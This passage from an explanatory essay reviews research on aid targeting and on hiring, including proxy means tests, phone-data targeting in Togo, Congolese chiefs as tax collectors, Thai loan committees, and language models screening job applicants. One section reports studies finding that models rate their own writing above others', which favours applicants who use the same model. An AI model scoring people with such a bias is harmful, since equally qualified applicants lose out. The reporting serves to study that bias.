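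The Colombian evidence does not show that families give up useful possessions to look poor. Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues tested whether families do this in Indonesia in *The (Lack Of) Distortionary Effects of Proxy-Means Tests*. The government used a census of 25 million households to decide who could get aid, and in randomly selected provinces it added questions about flat-screen televisions and phone SIM cards.

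In a separate survey six months later, households in those provinces reported owning fewer televisions, but the difference faded over time. Television sales did not change, and neither did SIM card ownership, whether self-reported or measured with other data. Some people therefore seem to have hidden a television for a while, but there was no sign that they stopped buying them.

The two results are compatible. Colombian officials knew the whole formula and could change a score on paper, whereas an Indonesian family that went without a television would give up something it wanted for an uncertain chance of aid. As with phone use in Nairobi, people manipulate a record more when they give up little by doing so and know what they will gain. The Indonesian result might not hold for a possession that families could easily do without, or if the government published how much each item counted.

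### Phone records in Togo

A proxy means test needs up-to-date information on every household, and a village meeting needs people to gather. Both were difficult during the COVID-19 pandemic, when Togo wanted to send emergency cash but had no national register of households. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, used machine learning to estimate poverty from mobile phone records.

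The programme combined phone records with surveys and satellite images. According to J-PAL, it aimed to find the poorest 10 percent of households in the 100 poorest cantons (small administrative areas) and give them a total of $4 million from the charity GiveDirectly.

Aiken and colleagues measured exclusion errors, which occur when poor people miss out on aid. Their method, which used phone records, made 4 to 21 percent fewer of these errors than the location-based alternatives Togo's government was considering. But it would have made 9 to 35 percent more than methods that rely on a full household register, which Togo didn't have. Phone records were therefore a useful substitute in an emergency, but these results give little reason not to build a register.

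In a 2023 working paper based on a randomized trial of the Togolese payments, the same team reported a further limit of phone data. Surveys showed improvements in recipients' food security and mental health, but estimates of well-being based on phone records did not show similar gains. The researchers thought that phone records were probably poor at detecting short-term changes among rural people who were all fairly poor to begin with. A neighbour might easily notice that a family had started eating properly again, or had stopped. The method also cannot assess people without phones, because they have no records to analyse.

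### Chiefs as tax collectors in Congo

Governments also use local knowledge to decide whom to tax. *Local Elites as State Capacity* (Balán, Bergeron and colleagues, 2022) studied property tax collection in a city in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The study randomly assigned neighbourhoods, with 45,162 properties in all, to either state agents or local chiefs.

Households were 3.2 percentage points more likely to pay when a chief collected the tax. Because few households paid in either case, the increase raised revenue by 44 percent.

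The chiefs might have been more persuasive than the state agents, or they might have known better whom to visit. Suppose a collector can visit 100 of 500 households, and 50 of the 500 would pay if asked. A collector who chooses at random will find about 10 of those 50, but a chief who knows which families have money might find 25 without being any more persuasive. To separate the two explanations, the researchers had state agents in some neighbourhoods consult the chief before collecting. The results suggest that the chiefs' advantage came mainly from knowing which households were likely to pay.

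This is good evidence that informal knowledge can improve an official decision even when money is involved, and it suggests that chiefs can pass on some of what they know to outsiders. But the chiefs took more bribes than the state agents did. Balán and colleagues found no sign that this reduced trust in the government or willingness to pay tax. Households that had to pay a bribe still lost money, though, and a government that looked only at its revenue would not notice that loss.

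### Village loan committees in Thailand

The Congolese chiefs raised more money for the state by using what they knew. Local committees in Thailand had worse results with public loans. In 2001 the government launched the Million Baht programme, which gave every village one million baht (about $24,000) to lend, according to the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB). Elected villagers decided which of their neighbours could borrow.

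*Targeting Credit through Community Members* (Vera-Cossio, 2022) found that the committees favoured villagers who were richer, less productive and connected to local elites. This threatened the programme's survival, which depended on borrowers repaying the money so that others could use it. The committees probably knew which neighbours were poor or ran productive farms, but did not direct the money to them.

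Connections can help a borrower even without favouritism, because a committee member already knows whether her friend is reliable but would have to spend time finding out about a stranger. Vera-Cossio concluded in a 2019 version of the study that both this difference in information and favouritism helped connected households borrow. Better information about unconnected villagers might therefore have corrected part of the bias.

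The contrast with Indonesia is probably due partly to how the two programmes worked. The Indonesian villagers ranked everyone, mostly in front of one another, for a single $3 payment that recipients did not have to repay. The Thai committees controlled a much larger sum and had to weigh need against productivity and the risk of default, which made it easier to defend a loan to a friend. But the countries also differ in other ways, and no experiment has compared the two arrangements directly.

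In Thailand, households with connections borrowed from the village fund. Some of this credit eventually reached households without connections, which the committees had passed over, through informal loans at higher interest than the programme charged.

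## Job applicants assessed by language models

Neighbours and chiefs can supply details that formulas leave out, but someone has to go and ask them. A large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, can read an ordinary paragraph or hold a spoken conversation at little cost. Employers have long gathered soft information from cover letters and interviews, and they can now automate part of that work. But applicants can use language models too, and may present themselves differently when a machine assesses them.

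### What a cover letter used to show

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied Freelancer.com, where employers post one-off jobs and freelancers reply with a price and a short proposal, much like a cover letter. The data cover about 61,000 small coding jobs and 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and in April 2023 the platform added its own tool for writing proposals.

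Galdin and Silbert used a language model to measure how well each freelancer's proposal fitted the job. The model answered nine questions about each proposal, such as whether the freelancer had clearly read the job description, giving a score from 0 to 18. Proposals copied almost word for word from one of the freelancer's earlier applications got no credit for tailoring. In a small check, the model's scores were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' scores were to each other.

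| Measure | Before ChatGPT | From March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut that helps a freelancer as much as raising the score by one standard deviation | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Change in the chance of a five-star result for each extra point | +1.7 percentage points | none |

Before ChatGPT, employers looked closely at how well freelancers tailored their proposals to the job, and the best-scoring proposals won jobs nearly four times as often as the average one. Freelancers spent only about a minute and a half, on average, reading the job description and writing a proposal, so the text can't have contained much evidence of skill. It mainly showed that the freelancer had made an effort, and those who did tended to do the job well.

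This is an example of signalling, which the economist Michael Spence described in 1973. Suppose a tailored proposal brings in an extra $3 of work on average. Writing it takes time worth $1 to a capable freelancer, who quickly sees what the job involves, and $4 to a less capable one. Only the capable freelancer writes one, so employers can use the proposal to judge ability. If software writes proposals for free, both freelancers send one and employers can no longer use it to tell them apart.

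Proposals on Freelancer.com were informative because capable people found them easier to write, whereas in the Nairobi experiment such differences in effort made predictions worse. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* makes the related point that the effect of applicants' AI use on screening depends on whether experts gain the most from it.

Proposals written with the platform's tool scored 11.9 on average, and those that took longer scored lower. The time a freelancer spent on an application still predicted a five-star result almost as well as before, but employers cannot see that time and could no longer judge effort from the proposal.

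### Who loses when letters stop working

Galdin and Silbert estimated who would lose if proposals gave employers no information. They fitted a model of the market to data from before ChatGPT, then used it to simulate hiring without proposals. Employers in the simulation hired freelancers in the top fifth of ability 19 percent less often and those in the bottom fifth 14 percent more often. Capable freelancers tend to have higher costs, so they do badly when employers must choose mainly on price. Visible facts such as a freelancer's reputation on the platform explained only about 3 percent of the variation in ability. Wages in the simulation fell by 5 percent, and employers were about as well off as before because lower prices made up for weaker work.

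The 19 and 14 percent figures are predictions for an extreme case, and employers still gave proposals some weight in 2024. The raw data only partly fit the simulation. The average winning bid fell from $113 to $108 after ChatGPT's release, as expected, but the share of jobs that went to the lowest bidder also fell, from 24 to 16 percent, when stronger price competition should have raised it. This may be partly because the number of applicants per job had doubled.

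Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same platform over the six months after the tool arrived. They also found that cover letters became less informative, but that employers relied more on other evidence, such as past work on the platform. They found no effect on wages or on how often employers and freelancers matched. The number of matches can stay the same while different people get the jobs, so this result is consistent with the simulated change in who gets hired.

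Relying on past work favours applicants who already have some. In Galdin and Silbert's later data, 84 percent of freelancers had applied for work without ever having won a job on the platform. A good proposal had been one of the few ways they could stand out. They are in much the same position as borrowers with little credit history, and better writing software doesn't help them.

### Presenting oneself to a machine

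Applicants also change what they say about themselves. For *AI assessment changes human behavior*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) ran 12 studies with 13,342 participants in total. People who expected an AI to assess them described themselves as more analytical and less intuitive than people who expected a human assessor.

In one study, 1,138 people rated how analytically they approach tasks, on a scale from 1 to 7. Some believed nobody would assess their answers, so their ratings give a rough idea of how they see themselves.

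| Expected assessor | Average analytical rating |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 5.42 |
| A human | 5.60 |
| An AI | 5.85 |

People adjusted their answers for a human too, but the shift for an AI was more than twice as large.

In another study, 1,789 people ranked eight of their own attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, knowing that the ranking would decide whether they joined a paid research pool. The ranks of the four analytical attributes add up to between 10 (all four at the top) and 26 (all four at the bottom). People who expected an algorithm to assess them ranked the analytical attributes slightly but clearly higher, with a median total of 16, compared with 18 for those who expected a person.

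People seem to present themselves as more analytical to an AI assessor because they believe AI values analytical people. When Goergen and colleagues asked participants to write down why an algorithm might also be able to focus on emotion and intuition, those participants presented themselves as slightly less analytical than people facing a human assessor. Telling participants that an AI would handle the early stages but a human would make the final decision reduced the emphasis on analytical traits but did not remove it.

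The shift could affect who gets a job. If an employer required a rating above 6, 27 percent of participants would qualify only when they expected an AI to assess them. But Goergen and colleagues chose that cutoff as an illustration, and some people would cross it simply because their answers vary each time they fill in a questionnaire. Most participants were online volunteers, many of them applying for imaginary positions, and no study followed anyone into a job. In a field test with 278 freelancers on the platform Upwork, applicants for an AI-assessed job rated themselves 4.41, compared with 4.02 among applicants for a human-assessed job, although the researchers could not guarantee random assignment.

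Such a shift is manipulation, and it could distort a ranking because younger people shifted more than older ones. These applicants guessed in the same direction about what the AI assesses, and they may have been wrong, whereas the phone users in Nairobi mostly failed to guess a secret rule. The European Union and New York City require employers to disclose their use of AI in hiring. A notice that mentions AI without explaining what it assesses could encourage applicants to act on this guess.

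### Models that favour their own writing

A language model may have preferences that neither the employer nor the applicant intended. In 2024 Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found that models tend to rate their own summaries of news articles above those written by people or other models, and that the models best at recognizing their own text favoured it most.

In 2025, Jiannan Xu, Gujie Li and Jane Yi Jiang tested whether language models favour their own writing when they assess job applicants. They asked models to choose between versions of the same résumé, some written by people and some by models. The models generally chose their own versions, even after the researchers controlled for differences in quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 percent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified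 applicants who wrote their own résumés. Simple countermeasures cut the bias by more than half.

These were simulations, so they don't show how many real applicants lost jobs this way, but they do identify a proxy for applicant quality that nobody chose to use. An applicant could gain an advantage by finding out which model an employer uses, and someone who writes well without help could lose out.

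The Freelancer.com results suggest a wider problem with automated screening. Employers there had learned by 2024 to give less weight to tailored proposals. A screening program that still rewarded tailoring, as measured by the researchers' nine questions, would have shortlisted high scorers who were no more likely than other freelancers to do the job well, even if it had read every proposal correctly.

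### AI interviews in the Philippines

The strongest evidence in favour of language models in hiring comes from a field experiment at PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm that fills customer service jobs in the Philippines. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) tested an AI voice agent that interviewed applicants by phone. The firm received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025, of which 67,056 were eligible. It randomly assigned 40,103 of these applicants to an AI interviewer, 13,557 to a human interviewer, and 13,396 to a group that could choose between the two.

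Human and AI interviewers used the same guide, which covered up to 14 topics, and both could ask follow-up questions. A full interview took 10 to 20 minutes, and applicants then took a language and reasoning test. In every case, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and test results and decided whether to make an offer. The experiment therefore tested AI as a way of gathering information that people then judged.

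| Share of all applicants | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

AI interviews led to 12 percent more offers, 18 percent more people starting work and 17 percent more still employed after a month. Nearly half of the recruiters surveyed had expected retention to be worse.

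The gain in retention came entirely from more people starting the job. Of those who started, 82 percent were still there a month later, whether an AI or a person had interviewed them. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports that people who started after an AI interview were 6 percent more likely to stay, but the study's figure covers everyone who accepted an offer, including those who never turned up. Getting more people to start is still valuable to a call centre, because many who accept an offer miss the training or fail a client's checks.

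Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add in a later version of *Voice AI in Firms* that people hired after AI interviews were no less productive. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI recruitment, cautions that the evidence comes from one provider, one labour market and one type of job. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the firm after the study ended.

### Why the AI interviews did better

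Transcripts suggest that the AI was more thorough than human recruiters. Half of its interviews covered at least ten topics, compared with a quarter of those by recruiters, who more often ended a call early because an applicant seemed unsuitable. Applicants also had longer exchanges with the AI. In the human interviews, covering more topics and having longer exchanges were both associated with a higher chance of an offer. However, about 5 percent of applicants refused to continue with the AI, and another 7 percent of its calls had technical problems.

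Part of the gain may come from faster interviews rather than better information. Applicants could talk to the AI at any time, including straight after the invitation, and many were applying to several firms at once. Some good applicants may have taken another job while waiting for a human interviewer. But part of the delay moved to a later stage, because recruiters still had to review every interview.

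Jabarian and Henkel's (2026) explanation is that AI reduces the differences between interviewers. Suppose one recruiter always asks about night shifts and another usually forgets. Two equally suitable applicants could then get different results depending on which recruiter interviewed them. An AI that asks every applicant about night shifts removes this inconsistency, and it can still ask follow-up questions when an applicant mentions a sick parent.

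Recruiters gave AI interviews less weight than their own, even though the AI interviews were less noisy and a less noisy signal normally deserves more weight, as with credit scores. Among applicants who came in person, a one standard deviation rise in the interview score raised the chance of an offer by about 10 percentage points if the recruiter had conducted the interview, and by about 7 if the AI had. After AI interviews, recruiters relied more on the language test. They may have distrusted the AI, or learned things from talking to an applicant that they could not get from a recording, but the experiment cannot distinguish these explanations.

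Applicants seemed content, and their satisfaction was about the same whether an AI or a human interviewed them, though they found the AI less natural. Among those interviewed by the AI, 3.3 percent reported gender discrimination, compared with 6.0 percent of those interviewed by a human. However, only 14 percent of the people invited to take the survey completed it.

Of the applicants who were offered a choice and made one, 78 percent picked the AI interviewer. They had slightly lower test scores than those who picked a human, so the choice contains information about the applicant. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a follow-up project that examines this signal. If recruiters started to use it, applicants would have a reason to choose the interviewer that made them look better, even if they preferred the other.

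### Does a better interview weaken the trade-off?

Standard forms make applicants easy to compare but omit details that free conversation brings out. In the Philippine experiment, the AI interviews were more consistent than those by human recruiters and also drew out more relevant detail. The human recruiters had been leaving out topics that were already in the interview guide. This is good evidence that the trade-off between consistency and detail was weaker than it looked, at least for this kind of hiring.

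However, the AI replaced a short phone call or meeting between strangers. A recruiter who handles hundreds of applicants knows far less about each one than a loan officer knows about a shop he has visited for years. The results provide little evidence about what would happen if software replaced the loan officer. Jabarian thinks that today's voice AI probably suits high-volume, structured roles best.

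The applicants also had little time to learn what the interviews rewarded. The AI told them that a human would make the decision, and in Goergen and colleagues' work, expecting a human decision reduced the change in how people presented themselves. Applicants might behave differently if an AI also scored them, or after a few years of advice videos on how to pass. A live interview is harder to fake than a letter, but software that suggests answers during the call could make faking easier.

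An interview can also show how much an applicant wants a job, as cover letters used to. *Better Together* (2025) describes field experiments in which employers added an AI interview of 30 to 40 minutes to résumé screening. Only about a quarter of the invited applicants completed it, so finishing may show that applicants really want the job, whatever they say in the interview. But this test is hard on people with little free time, such as parents who work full time, and it would stop working if software could take the interview for applicants.

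### Can language models capture informal knowledge?

Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues (2025), in *Meaning Is Not A Metric*, argue that language models can make cultural context legible on a scale not possible before. They borrow the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's distinction between thin description, which reports behaviour without its context, and thick description, which explains what it means to the people involved. For example, a thin description of an employee might record that she sold 40 insurance policies last month, while a thick one might add that she gave her best leads to a struggling trainee.

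Large organizations have relied on thin records because only people could write and interpret thick ones, which was slow and expensive. Kommers and colleagues propose having a language model write a scoring guide for each situation and apply it, while human experts check a sample. They don't expect one correct reading, and want such systems to preserve conflicting interpretations. They also warn that a system might present a narrow measure as something deeper, or work so well that a government could use it for surveillance.

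Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, takes nearly the opposite view of some tasks, and names them after metis, Scott's term for practical knowledge. *Operational metis* is familiarity with a particular system, such as a pilot's knowledge of a harbour, and software can gradually absorb it. *Constitutive metis* is knowledge that formalizing destroys. Li's example is an oncologist planning treatment with a patient and her family. The patient may form her idea of "quality of life" only during that conversation, partly through the doctor's questions, so there may be nothing to record beforehand.

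Li argues that larger models will not overcome this limit, because it comes from the nature of the task. AI can help when information is missing, but not when people disagree about what it means. Some decisions also need a person to take responsibility for them, however good the software is. Li therefore wants people to lead such work with AI in support, and warns that someone who merely reviews an AI's recommendation tends to accept it uncritically. Li's examples include university admissions but not hiring.

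The Freelancer.com study partly supports Kommers and colleagues. A language model applied a scoring guide to well over a million proposals, and its scores largely agreed with human readers' judgments, so it could read context at scale. But the study also challenges their view that the main problem with metrics is their format, because the proposals were ordinary prose and still lost their value once they became easy to produce. Kommers and colleagues recognize that measuring something can change it, but they offer no way to stop people from manipulating a thick description, and their paper contains no experiment.

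The Philippine experiment is some evidence against a broad reading of Li. If human conversation produced essential knowledge that a machine could not obtain, hiring should have got worse when the AI took over the interviews, but by the available measures it didn't. The AI gave recruiters no recommendation, so they weren't simply deferring to it. But much of what recruiters needed was missing information, such as whether an applicant could commute or work nights, which Li would expect AI to handle. Choosing a head teacher when parents and staff disagree about what the school needs would be a better test of Li's argument.

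Goergen and colleagues' results fit one part of Li's argument, that what people reveal depends on who is asking. However, their participants also changed their answers for a human assessor, so the effect isn't specific to machines. Li's central claim is hard to disprove, because whenever software succeeds at a task, a defender can say that the task needed only operational knowledge. To make the claim testable, Li would have to say in advance which hiring decisions depend on knowledge that formalizing destroys, and what would go wrong if employers automated them.

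None of these studies compares a model's assessment of an interview with the judgement of someone who has worked with the applicant for years. There is also no evidence on whether recruiters become worse at interviewing when they stop doing it, or whether the gains in the Philippines would last once applicants had learned to prepare for the AI.

The Philippine firm could test the first of these questions fairly easily, because 19 percent of its applicants came through referrals. It could ask the people who referred them to predict privately who would still be in the job after a year, as the business owners in Amravati predicted one another's profits. If those predictions were more accurate than a model's predictions from the interview transcript and test scores, the referrers would know something the interview did not reveal.
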